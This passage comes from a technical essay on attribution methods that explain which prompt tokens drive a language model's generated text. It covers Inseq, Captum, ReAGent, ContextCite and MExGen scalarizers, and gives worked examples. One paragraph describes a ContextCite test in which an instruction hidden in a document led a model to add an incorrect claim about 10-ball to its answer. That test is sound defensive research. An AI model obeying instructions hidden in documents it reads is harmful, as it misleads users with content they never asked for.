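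Sarti and colleagues show such a table for a translation model that turned "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch. The model wrote "De leraar verliest zijn baan", in which the teacher is a man ("leraar") who loses his job ("zijn baan"). These are the columns for the noun and the pronoun, with scores from gradient times input:

| Input token | Score for "leraar" | Score for "zijn" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.08 | 0.03 |
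| teacher | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| loses | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| her | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| job | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| De | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| leraar | not yet written | 0.13 |
| verliest | not yet written | 0.18 |

In the column for "zijn", the mistaken word, the English "teacher" scores only 0.03, while the model's own "leraar" scores 0.13 and "verliest" 0.18. Sarti and colleagues suspect a bias towards masculine forms, which shows in both the noun and the pronoun. Yet "her", the word that the model mistranslated, has the highest score in the column, 0.21. The score measures how strongly "her" affected the prediction, but not whether it affected it in the right way.

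Inseq users can leave the model's own tokens out of the table for models like this one, which process the source text and the translation separately. Sarti and colleagues advise keeping them in most cases, because some decisions depend on them. For example, a model that has answered a question with "yes" stops writing largely because it has already written "yes".

Captum, a library from Meta, treats the prompt differently. Users decide what counts as a feature and what replaces it. In the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", the features can be the name, the city, the state, the job and the pronoun, and the baseline for the city can be another city, such as Seattle. Replacing only the token "Palm" would create a Florida town that doesn't exist. Miglani and colleagues computed Shapley values for the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking":

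| | golf | hiking | cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

The scores must be changes in log-probability, Captum's default, although Miglani and colleagues describe them as effects on the probability of each interest. The golf column adds up to 3.13, and no probability can rise by more than 1. A score of 1.08 therefore means that "Palm Coast" multiplies the probability of "golf" by about 2.9. Miglani and colleagues point out that "Dave" and "His" make golf more likely and cooking less likely, which may reflect a gender bias.

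Captum's source code shows that it returns a table of this kind along with one list of scores for the whole output, except with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which give only the list. Captum changes the prompt, appends the original output token by token and records each token's probability, so it never regenerates the output. It returns no scores for the model's own tokens, although the code for gradient methods computes them and then discards them.

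### Do classifier methods work on a single step?

Neither library guarantees that its scores are faithful, and Sarti and colleagues say that Inseq has no built-in way to test this. Treating generation as a series of classifications lets the formulas run on each next-token prediction, but their results might still be poor. In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) argued that a method that is faithful on an encoder classifier might not be faithful on a decoder that writes text. Researchers had tested attribution methods for text mostly on encoder models such as BERT, where the representation of a word can draw on the words both before and after it. Most text generators are decoder models, where each token can draw only on earlier ones.

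"ReAGent" proposes a method of the same name that needs only the model's output probabilities. The method starts by giving each token in the context a random score. In each round, it picks about 30% of these tokens at random and replaces them with words predicted by RoBERTa, an encoder model trained to fill in blanks. If the probability of the token being explained falls, the scores of the replaced tokens go up and the others go down. The method stops when it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the token being explained is still among the model's three most probable ones.

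Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven existing methods on three writing tasks, using six decoder models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They used two measures of faithfulness, both scaled so that random importance scores get 0. Averaged over the models, ReAGent came first on every task and both measures, with values from 1.02 to 5.40. Integrated Gradients came second in four of the six comparisons, and its values ranged from 0.05 to 1.87 across all six. Attention rollout, which combines the weights each layer of a model gives to earlier tokens, had values between −0.10 and 0.21.

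These results support a weaker claim than the original worry. The experiment included no encoder classifiers, so it can't show that a method becomes less faithful when it is applied to decoders instead. Integrated Gradients also varied a lot among the decoders. On one of the two measures, it averaged between 0.13 and 0.33 on the three OPT models and between 2.41 and 3.44 on the three GPT models. The tests also favored ReAGent, because it builds its scores from much the same measurement that they use, the change in the next-token prediction when part of the context is damaged.

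Later results favor gradients over attention. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to another decoder model and checked the token rankings by removing the top-ranked tokens or putting them back. The rankings beat random ones for 91% of the explained tokens in the removal test and for 78% when the top-ranked tokens were put back. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Mądry, 2025) reports that simple averages of attention weights are unreliable, which agrees with Zhao and Shan's findings. So at least one classifier method gives useful scores for single steps of a decoder, and the architecture alone is a weak reason to reject the step-by-step view.

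### One answer, 39,900 scores

The weaker point of the view is how it gets from the steps to the answer. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the answer 200. The first step has 100 input tokens, the next has 101, and the last has 299. Giving a score to every input at every step takes

200 · 100 + (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 20,000 + 19,900 = 39,900

scores, of which 19,900 fall on tokens that the model wrote itself. A classifier with 100 features would need 100 scores to explain its class. If the answer doubles to 400 tokens, the total rises to 119,800, and two thirds of the scores fall on the model's own tokens.

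The table doesn't show why the model gave the answer as a whole, because each of its 200 columns covers the prediction of a single token. Even the last step predicts only the last token, perhaps a full stop, given everything before it.

Adding up the columns gives one score per prompt token, but the sum can hide that token's effect on individual output tokens. In the table for Dave, "Palm Coast" has the largest score for golf, 1.08. Its scores for the three interests add up to −0.07, since the city makes hiking and cooking less likely once golf is in the list. The sum for "lawyer" is 0.59, so it looks like the most important detail by far. Walker and Ewetz object that the sum treats every output token as equally important. A reader who cares only about golf would choose different weights, which can't be obtained from the model.

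Text generation also differs from classification in how many outputs are possible and how many of them mean the same thing. An image classifier may have a few hundred classes, with a logit for each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, too many to list, and many of them have the same meaning. For example, "Le chien est noir" and "Le chien est de couleur noire" both translate "The dog is black". Suppose a small change to the prompt lowers the probability of the shorter sentence from 0.32 to 0.10 and raises that of the longer one from 0.01 to 0.23. The log-probability of the shorter sentence falls by 1.16, which looks like a large effect, but the model is exactly as likely as before to produce one of these two translations. A language model has no label for all the sentences that mean the dog is black, the way a classifier is trained with one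 label for all pictures of cats.

In the survey *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, Schneider (2024) describes a label as one decision that carries at most a few dozen bits of information. A generated text or image involves many decisions and can carry millions of bits. One can ask about the output's tone, style or meaning, and each question may have a different answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, therefore extend LIME and SHAP to generated text with a choice of scalarizers, which map the model's output to a number and in some cases can allow for differences in wording.

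### Explaining a number and explaining an output

By re-scoring this continuation about Dave's interests, an attribution method can measure how much the word "lawyer" raises the probability of "golf". But finding out whether the model would have written about golf if Dave had been a doctor requires regenerating the text, because that question is about what the model produces rather than the probability it assigns to a given word.

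Changing an input word can greatly lower a token's probability without changing the generated text, while a much smaller drop can change it. Suppose "golf" has a probability of 0.50 and "guitar" is next at 0.30. Changing "lawyer" to "doctor" lowers "golf" to 0.35 and leaves "guitar" where it is. The log-probability of "golf" drops by 0.36, but under greedy decoding the model still writes "golf". Now suppose "golf" starts at 0.41 and "guitar" at 0.40, and the same change lowers "golf" to 0.39 and leaves "guitar" at 0.40. The log-probability of "golf" drops by only 0.05, but the model now writes "guitar".

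A tiny change can also flip a classifier's label, but that flip is the whole effect. Once a language model has written "guitar", every later step has a different input from before, so the text may mention a band and leave out the hiking. The table for the original continuation doesn't cover these changes, because it only has columns for the words in that continuation.

Attribution methods can also be applied to text the model didn't generate. Inseq and Captum both accept a text from the user and explain its probability, however low. Sarti and colleagues use this to compare the Dutch translation with one that has the gender-neutral "leerkracht" for the teacher and "haar" ("her") for the pronoun. In the pronoun's column, the score of the Dutch noun was 0.18 higher. This comparison is useful for studying the model's associations, but it can't explain why the model wrote "haar", since the model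 wrote "zijn". Sarti and colleagues also warn that the approach is limited when the supplied text is very different from what the model would write.

### Stating which question is meant

Nguyen proposes writing down the question along with the scores, in a specification called the Attribution Contract. It has five parts:

- The score is the number that the method divides among the features, such as a log-probability. This is the scalar target, and the name is not to be confused with the attribution scores.
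- What is held fixed covers anything that stays at its actual value while the method changes other things.
- The output being explained is the part of the result that the question is about, for example one token or a whole sentence.
- The generative process is the order in which the model produces its output.
- The eligible features are the parts of the input that may receive attribution scores.

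For a classifier, naming the class settles most of this. The class is the output, its log-probability is the target, the process is a single run, nothing is held fixed and all input features are eligible. For an autoregressive model Nguyen describes three settings, shown here for the translation of "The dog is black". (Three more are for diffusion models.)

| Setting | Scalar target | Held fixed | Output explained | Process | Eligible features |
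|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | log p(class given input) | nothing | the class | one run | all input features |
| Local next-token | log p("noir" given prompt and "Le chien est") | nothing | "noir" | token by token | prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | log p("noir" given prompt and "Le chien est") | "Le chien est" | "noir" | token by token | prompt |
| Span-level | log p("Le chien est noir" given prompt) | all four French words | "Le chien est noir" | token by token | prompt |

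In Nguyen's illustration, Integrated Gradients in the local setting gives most of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely to follow. In the prompt-conditioned setting, it gives credit mainly to "black". Both results explain the same number from the same run of the model. They contradict each other only if both are treated as answers to the same question, such as where the meaning of "noir" comes from. Nguyen warns in particular against treating credit for the model's own words as an answer to a question about the prompt.

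Holding the prefix fixed removes its scores and also changes the prompt's. The function x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂ from earlier can stand in for a language model if x₁ is the prompt and x₂ the prefix. When both can receive credit and the baseline is (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 2 to the prompt and 1 to the prefix. To hold the prefix fixed, we set its baseline to its actual value, so the baseline becomes (0, 1). The prefix then scores 0 and the prompt 3, because the prompt gets all the credit for the interaction. On a real model, the order of the features can change too. When Nguyen switched from the local to the prompt-conditioned setting, the two rankings of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63, and about half of the top five tokens were different.

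Scores in the span-level setting are harder to interpret than they look because they sum only the direct effects on the four words. Nguyen writes that a prompt word can affect a later output word indirectly, through its effect on the words in between. But this setting holds all the output words fixed, so replacing "dog" with "cat" in the prompt cannot turn "chien" into "chat", and the calculation leaves out any effect "chat" would have had on later words.

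The contract helps with comparing tools, since two methods may disagree only because they measure different things. Nguyen places both Inseq and Captum in the local setting, with the prefix eligible for attribution. That fits Inseq's usual tables, but Captum returns scores only for the prompt. When Captum alters the prompt and holds the output fixed, its table matches the prompt-conditioned setting, and its list of scores for the whole output matches the span-level setting.

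Two people can agree on all five parts and still get different scores, because the contract doesn't specify the baseline. Palm Coast could look important for golf if the baseline is Seattle, but might not if it is another Florida resort. The contract also doesn't specify which question to ask. Nguyen says that this depends on the purpose of the explanation, and that the list of settings is not exhaustive. None of the three autoregressive settings covers whether Dave would still have played golf as a doctor, because they all explain the probability of words already in the text.

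## Which number can stand in for a whole text?

Someone must choose a scalarizer before an attribution method can explain a whole answer, and different scalarizers detect different changes to the answer. Suppose a user asks a language model "What is the capital of France? Thank you!" and the model writes "Paris." Without the "Thank you!", it writes "It is Paris." For simplicity, assume the first word of the answer determines the rest. With the "Thank you!", "Paris." has a probability of 0.6 and "It is Paris." has 0.3. Without it, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. Other answers share the remaining 0.1 in both cases.

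Removing "Thank you!" lowers the log-probability of "Paris." by log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, so the phrase looks important. But the new answer means almost the same as the original. Their similarity of meaning is perhaps 0.97, down from 1, which gives the phrase a score of 0.03. Suppose that removing "France" instead lowers the probability of "Paris." to 0.02 and makes the model ask which country the user means. Then "France" scores 3.40 by log-probability and perhaps 0.90 by similarity of meaning. "Thank you!" therefore gets about half the score of "France" by log-probability and about a thirtieth by similarity of meaning.

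### The log-probability of the original text

The most common scalarizer re-scores the original output y₁, …, yₘ after an altered prompt x̃:

S(x̃) = log p(y₁ | x̃) + log p(y₂ | x̃, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x̃, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide this sum by m and call the result Log Prob. For a single output, m is constant, so the division shrinks every difference by the same factor and doesn't change the order of the features. The division matters when comparing explanations of short and long answers, because a sum over more tokens tends to be larger.

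Log Prob requires the model's probability for each token of the original output, given every altered prompt. Many commercial services return only text, and some return probabilities for just the few most likely tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that those few probabilities may not be enough, because an altered prompt can make an original output token so unlikely that it drops off the list.

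With this scalarizer, only the exact original string counts as the same output. The score falls when probability moves from "Paris." to "It is Paris.", just as it does when probability moves to "Lyon."

The sum also gives every token the same weight. Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Answer in a full sentence" and the fact "The capital of France is Paris", and the model writes "It is Paris." The table shows hypothetical drops in log-probability when each part of the prompt is removed.

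| Output token | Drop without the instruction | Drop without the fact |
|---|---|---|
| It | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| is | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Paris | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| . | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The instruction scores highest, although it had no effect on the name of the city. Its whole score comes from a full stop and two function words, which carry grammar rather than content. "It" counts as much as "Paris", and a long answer has many more tokens like "It". The SHAP library's default method for text, PartitionSHAP, returns separate scores for each output token. Monteiro Paes and colleagues summed them to get one score per input span, which also weights the tokens equally.

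### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the probability of the original text to find out which sentences of a document led a model to its response. The method has five steps:

1. The model reads a document of d sentences and a question, and writes a response R.
2. The program draws a random vector v of zeros and ones, with one entry per sentence, and deletes the sentences whose entry is 0. On average this removes half the document.
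3. The model re-scores R on what is left, which gives the probability f(v) = p(R | shortened document, question).
4. The program converts this probability to log-odds, g(v) = log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))].
5. After n rounds of steps 2 to 4, a regression finds the constant b and the weights w₁, …, w_d that make Σᵢ (g(vᵢ) − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ·Σⱼ |wⱼ| as small as possible, up to constant factors. The weight of a sentence is its attribution score.

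The regression produces a linear surrogate, a simple model that approximates how the language model's probability for R changes when parts of the document are deleted. ContextCite therefore closely resembles LIME, except that it weights all random subsets equally, however much of the document they leave out.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the conversion in step 4 a logit transform, but its result is not the raw score that a model computes for a token. They use it because a probability stays between 0 and 1, while a linear function can take any value. The conversion changes the scores for a short answer. In the Paris example, the log-odds of "Paris." fall from 0.41 to −2.20, a drop of 2.60, while the log-probability falls by 1.79. The probability of a long response is usually so small that 1 − f(v) is almost exactly 1, so the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability. ContextCite therefore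 also treats a paraphrase as a different output.

The penalty λ·Σⱼ |wⱼ| in step 5, known as LASSO, pushes most of the weights to exactly 0. Without it, the regression would have no unique solution when there are fewer rounds than sentences. One example in *ContextCite* uses only 32 rounds to find which of 98 sentences were responsible for Llama-3-8B's response about the weather in Antarctica. Two were. The log-odds from the random deletions formed four clusters, one for each combination of these two sentences being present or absent. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate fits well. If the response had needed both sentences at once, as in the term 2·x₁·x₂ from the earlier example, no pair of weights could have matched all four clusters.

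LASSO relies on the assumption that a few input sentences account for most of the effect on the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by deleting sentences one at a time and counting those whose removal changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least 2. For news summaries and answers based on Wikipedia, the count was often small even when the documents were long. Their later paper, *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used the same combination of log-odds and LASSO to attribute outputs to single tokens.

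ContextCite's main practical advantage is that it needs few extra runs of the model. Documents in one of the test datasets averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out would need about 166 extra runs per document, while ContextCite used 32. The evaluation deleted the sentences each method scored highest and measured how far the log-probability of the response dropped. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, semantic similarity and leave-one-out on three datasets and two models. Because the evaluation also uses log-probability, it shows that the surrogate predicts log-probability well, but not that log-probability was the right number to choose.

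Users can also ask about one statement within the response. The method then re-scores only the tokens of that statement and keeps the earlier part of the response fixed. A test by Cohen-Wang and colleagues shows how this can help. They hid an instruction in a document and checked whether ContextCite gave it the highest score, which it did more than 95% of the time. One of the failures involved an article about a Japanese pool player with a hidden instruction to talk about 10-ball, a variant of the game. The model wrote much the same answer as it would have without the instruction, but added an incorrect mention of 10-ball. ContextCite ranked the instruction in the top three but not first, probably because most of the words in the answer owed their probability to the genuine article and together outweighed the few words about 10-ball. Scoring only the phrase about 10-ball should have ranked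 the instruction higher.

### Comparing the original with a new text

If a service returns only text, the only option is to regenerate the output, and the scalarizer measures how similar the new output y is to the original output y°. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose five similarity measures in their framework, MExGen.

- Sim turns each text into a single embedding and takes the cosine of the angle between them, ⟨e(y), e(y°)⟩ / (‖e(y)‖·‖e(y°)‖). Texts with the same general content score close to 1.
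- BERTScore computes an embedding for every token in its context, pairs up similar tokens from the two texts and measures how well they match. A text scores high if most of its words have a counterpart in the other.
- BARTScore gives the new text to a second language model and computes the average log-probability with which that model would write the original. Here the new output counts as the same if the original can be recovered from it.
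- SUMM does nearly the same with a summarization model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reconstructed it from the source code of the SHAP library, which applies it to models that return only text.
- Log NLI uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and takes the log-odds that y follows from y°.

Log NLI checks whether the new text follows from the original, so it can miss a dropped fact. If the original is "Paris is the capital and has two million inhabitants" and the new text is "Paris is the capital", Log NLI treats the two as equivalent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore allow a version that also checks whether the original follows from the new text and combines the two probabilities.

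None of these measures reflects what the user wanted to know. In the diagram Monteiro Paes and colleagues use to introduce MExGen, someone asks where Beyoncé was born, and the model answers "She was born and raised in Houston". When the relevant sentence is removed from the context, the model answers "Not in the context", and the similarity to the original answer is 0.01. When the words "and raised" are removed instead, the model answers "She was born in Houston". The similarity drops to 0.4, even though this still fully answers the question.

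Similarity measures also miss changes in probability that leave the text unchanged. In the earlier example, where the probability of "golf" fell from 0.50 to 0.35 but greedy decoding still chose it, they all give the altered prompt word a score of 0. Gradient methods can't be used with these measures, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful gradient. If the model samples its tokens, the similarity also varies from run to run, even when the prompt stays the same.

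### The chosen text against a named alternative

One can also ask why the model wrote one thing rather than another. For an output a and an alternative b, the number to explain is

S(x̃) = log p(a | x̃) − log p(b | x̃).

If a and b are single tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that depends on all the logits, and this term cancels because it is the same for both tokens. An influence that raises both logits by the same amount also cancels. When the model translates "The dog is black", the prefix "Le chien est" makes both "noir" and "blanc" likely, so much of its effect cancels and "black" stands out more clearly as the reason for "noir".

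The user has to supply the alternative, and the scores depend on it. In the Paris example, comparing "Paris." with "It is Paris." picks out what made the answer short. The difference in log-probability is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 with "Thank you!" and log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 without it, so the phrase scores 2.77. Comparing "Paris." with "Lyon." instead picks out what made the answer the right city. If "Lyon." has a probability of, say, 0.006 with the phrase and 0.001 without it, "Paris." is a hundred times as probable as "Lyon." in both cases, and the phrase scores 0.

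According to Nguyen, *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) showed that explaining a token against an alternative gives different and more interpretable scores than explaining it alone. The method needs the probabilities of both outputs and works best when there is an obvious alternative, which a 200-token summary usually doesn't have.

### All possible next tokens at once

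At a single step, one can also compare the model's complete lists of next-token probabilities before and after a change. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σₖ p(k | x) · log [p(k | x) / p(k | x̃)],

where k runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 if every token keeps its probability and positive otherwise. For the first word of the answer about Paris, removing "Thank you!" gives a divergence of about 0.8.

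The divergence detects changes that the log-probability of the chosen token misses. Suppose the first word is "Paris", "It" or "Lyon" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and deleting a word from the prompt changes these to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The log-probability of "Paris" stays the same, so the deleted word scores 0, but the divergence is 0.22. However, a divergence has no sign, so it can't distinguish a word that raised the probability of "Paris" from one that lowered it. It also requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

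The divergence also doesn't work with the plain gradient, because it is at its minimum of 0 when the prompt is unchanged, and the slope at a minimum is 0 for every feature. A gradient-based method has to use the curvature instead, which for this divergence is a matrix called the Fisher information. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu et al., 2026) includes a variant named Fisher, which Nguyen describes as attributing the full predictive distribution. The other two variants explain one chosen logit (Semantic) and the model's confidence (Temperature). Nguyen notes that all three use the same algorithm and differ only in the number they explain.

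For the polite phrase, the scalarizers give these results:

| Number | What the model must provide | What has to stay the same for a score of 0 | Score of "Thank you!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | probabilities of the original tokens | the probability of "Paris." | 1.79 |
| Log-odds, as in ContextCite | probabilities of the original tokens | the probability of "Paris." | 2.60 |
| Similarity of meaning | text | the meaning of the answer | 0.03 |
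| Contrast with "It is Paris." | probabilities of both answers | the ratio of the two probabilities | 2.77 |
| Contrast with "Lyon." | probabilities of both answers | the ratio of the two probabilities | 0 |
| Divergence at the first word | probabilities of all tokens | every next-token probability | about 0.8 |

The rows have different units, so a 2.60 is not "more" than a 1.79. Only comparisons between features within a row mean anything.

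### How much the choice changes in practice

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how often different scalarizers lead to the same ranking of the input. MExGen scores the input in stages because each extra run on a long document takes a lot of computation. It first scores large units such as sentences, then splits the few highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again. For a document with 40 sentences of 20 words and a method that needs ten runs per unit, scoring all 800 words takes 8,000 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 400 runs. Splitting three of them into words gives 97 units, which take another 970 runs, for a total of 1,370.

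The scores come from one of three algorithms, the simplest of which is leave-one-out. C-LIME is a version of LIME that alters only a few units at a time and uses about five to ten runs per unit, whereas LIME uses thousands of runs by default. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by removing only units close to the one it is scoring. In all three, a scalarizer turns the output of each run into a number.

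In one experiment, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used C-LIME to explain news summaries generated by DistilBART, a small summarization model. In another, they used L-SHAP to explain Flan-T5-Large's answers to questions about short passages. Each experiment covered 1,000 examples. For every pair of scalarizers, they calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores and averaged it over the examples.

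| Scalarizer | Log Prob, summaries | Log Prob, answers | BERTScore, summaries | BERTScore, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Log NLI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The five similarity measures agree fairly well with one another, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.95, but Log Prob disagrees with all of them. This may reflect the difference between exact wording and meaning, but Log Prob also re-scores the original text while the other measures score a new one. Regeneration probably explains at least part of the gap, because BARTScore is also an average log-probability, computed on regenerated text, and on the summaries it agreed with Log Prob less than any other measure did. An experiment that changed only one of these two factors at a time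 could separate their effects.

The highest correlation, 0.95 between BARTScore and SUMM on the summaries, is less informative than it looks, because in the first version of the work Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran both on the same auxiliary model to see whether the two scores would coincide.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested how each scalarizer ranked the parts of the summarized articles. They removed the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of an article's tokens, and measured the damage with either the same scalarizer or a different one. The ranking from the scalarizer used for measurement usually did best, as expected. Log Prob did well in every test, and they recommend it whenever probabilities are available. For text-only services, BERTScore came closest to Log Prob, with a correlation of only 0.58 on summaries and 0.47 on answers, and Sim was similar. However, machine-learning practitioners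 in a survey preferred BERTScore's explanations to Log Prob's, so the choice of scalarizer depends on whether explanations are evaluated by removal tests or by practitioners' preferences.

### Three numbers for one token

Rankings can change even when the output is a single token and nobody disputes what counts as the same output. One example is the earlier comparison of three targets on 120 short questions, which Nguyen ran with Integrated Gradients on the model OLMoE. The model answered by greedy decoding in at most 16 tokens. The table gives the result for each pair of targets.

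| Targets compared | Rank correlation of prompt tokens | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The gap between logit and log-probability follows from softmax. Let zₖ be the logit of token k, pₖ its probability and y the token to be explained. Then

log p_y = z_y − log Σₖ exp zₖ,

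and the derivatives with respect to a feature xᵢ satisfy

∂log p_y/∂xᵢ = ∂z_y/∂xᵢ − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ.

The last term is the feature's average effect on all the logits, weighted by each token's probability. A word that raises every logit by 1 gets a positive score for the logit of "Paris" but a score of 0 for the log-probability of "Paris", because raising all the logits equally leaves that probability unchanged.

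Probability and log-probability are harder to tell apart. Their derivatives are related by

∂p_y/∂xᵢ = p_y · ∂log p_y/∂xᵢ.

At any point, p_y is the same for all features, so the gradients of the probability and the log-probability are proportional and rank the features identically. Leave-one-out also gives identical rankings, since the deletion that leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-probability. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and p_y changes along that path. When applied to the probability, it therefore gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely.

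Suppose the model responds only to feature A on the first half of the path, which raises the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. On the second half it responds only to feature B, which raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5. In log-probability, A gets log 10 = 2.30 and B gets log 5 = 1.61. In probability, A gets 0.09 and B gets 0.40. Both sets of scores are complete, but they rank the two features in opposite orders.

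The algebra proves that such reversals can happen, and the experiment suggests they are common, but the exact correlations may be unreliable. OLMoE routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and this selection can switch abruptly along the path. Nguyen found that even with 200 steps, the sum of the scores for the logit differed from the true change in output by a median of 47%. Errors of that size could add to the disagreement between targets. Repeating the experiment on a model without such switches would show how much of the disagreement remains.

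### Is the choice arbitrary?

These results support the obvious objection that if the most important word in a prompt depends on which number the analyst picked, the explanation may reveal more about the analyst than about the model. Nguyen replies that attribution scores have meaning only in relation to a specific question, and that the number is part of that question, which is why it belongs in the five-part Attribution Contract.

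The reply is convincing for the polite phrase. Someone who wants to know why the answer was so short should use the log-probability or the contrast with "It is Paris.", while someone asking why the model named Paris should use the similarity of meaning or the contrast with "Lyon." Most people can say which they want to know, and then the disagreement between the scores is not a problem.

Few users could say whether they are asking about a token's logit, log-probability or probability, yet someone debugging from the five highest-scoring input tokens would look at different words depending on the choice. Adding the same amount to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, even if the amount depends on the prompt. Two models could therefore behave identically but get different attribution scores for their logits, which counts against using the raw logit to explain behaviour. The choice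 between log-probability and probability depends on whether influence should be measured in ratios or in percentage points. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 is the same size as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 when measured in log-probability, but forty times smaller when measured in probability. For whole texts, log-probability is more practical because it can be summed over the generated tokens.

The objection is strongest for the similarity measures. An analyst comparing meanings must still choose one of five formulas and an auxiliary model to run it, and the question being studied doesn't determine either choice. The choice hardly matters when the measures rank the parts of the input similarly, as Sim and BERTScore mostly do. But if a word ranks highest under only one measure, that is weak evidence about the model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues advise trying several scalarizers on each new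 task, since the correlation between BERTScore and SUMM was 0.75 in one experiment and 0.83 in the other.

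## What happens when the model's own words become part of its input?

Every token that an autoregressive model writes is an output at one step and part of the input at all later steps. When a model translates "The dog is black" into French, "chien" is first an output to explain. From the next step on, it is also an input that can receive credit for "est" and "noir". So a prompt word can influence "noir" directly or through the French words generated before it.

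Causal inference researchers call a variable in the middle of such a chain a mediator. The direct effect of a prompt word on a later token is its influence when the tokens in between are held fixed. The total effect is its influence when those tokens can change too. Only the choice of tokens is held fixed for the direct effect. If the prompt changes, the model still recomputes its internal representation of "chien", and the direct effect includes any influence that travels through that representation.

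When applied to a single step, the classical methods measure direct effects, as Walker and Ewetz note about the scores of earlier tokens. Whether this is a problem depends on how much of the prompt's influence passes through the words the model generates in between.

### Two words, three numbers

Suppose the prompt is "Describe a loyal pet in two words". The model always begins with "Dogs" or "Cats" and continues with "run" or "nap". The first word is "Dogs" with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains "loyal" and 0.1 if it doesn't. The second word depends only on the first, and is "run" with probability 0.95 after "Dogs" and 0.05 after "Cats". The model writes "Dogs run", and we want to know how much "loyal" influenced that output.

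If we hold "Dogs" fixed and delete "loyal", the probability of "run" stays at 0.95. The direct effect of "loyal" on "run" is 0.

If the model writes both words anew, the probability that the second word is "run" is

0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.86 with "loyal", and

0.1 · 0.95 + 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.14 without it.

The total effect is 0.72, and all of it passes through the first word.

Re-scoring gives a third number. The probability of the exact text "Dogs run" is 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855 with "loyal" and 0.1 · 0.95 = 0.095 without it, so "loyal" gets a score of

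log(0.855/0.095) = log(0.9/0.1) + log(0.95/0.95) = log 9 + 0 = 2.20.

The whole score comes from the step that generated "Dogs". *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines its attribution score as a log ratio of this kind. It compares the probability of a fixed response with and without the information from one prompt token.

| What stays fixed | Score of "loyal" | Question it answers |
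|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 0 | Once the model has written "Dogs", does "loyal" still affect "run"? |
| nothing | 0.72 | How much does "loyal" change the chance that the second word is "run"? |
| "Dogs" and "run" | 2.20 | How strongly does "loyal" support the text "Dogs run"? |

The value 2.20 does not measure the total effect of "loyal" on the second word. If the second word were a coin flip regardless of the first word, "loyal" would have no effect on it, but re-scoring "Dogs run" would still give log(0.45/0.05) = 2.20.

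### When the effects point in opposite directions

A small change to the example gives the direct and total effects opposite signs. Suppose that "loyal" lowers the probability of "run" after "Dogs" from 0.95 to 0.85, and everything else stays the same. With "Dogs" held fixed, the direct effect of "loyal" is −0.10. But if the model writes both words itself, the probability of "run" is 0.9 · 0.85 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.77 with "loyal" and 0.14 without it, so the total effect is +0.63. Someone who relied on the direct effect and deleted "loyal" to get more answers with "run" would get far fewer.

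The direct effect also depends on which first word we hold fixed. It is −0.10 with "Dogs" and 0 with "Cats". The natural direct effect averages these values over the first words the model would have written without the change. Without "loyal", the model writes "Dogs" a tenth of the time, so the natural direct effect is 0.1 · (−0.10) = −0.01. The natural indirect effect leaves "loyal" out of the prompt but draws the first word as if "loyal" were there. This raises the probability of "run" from 0.14 to 0.86, so the natural indirect effect is 0.72.

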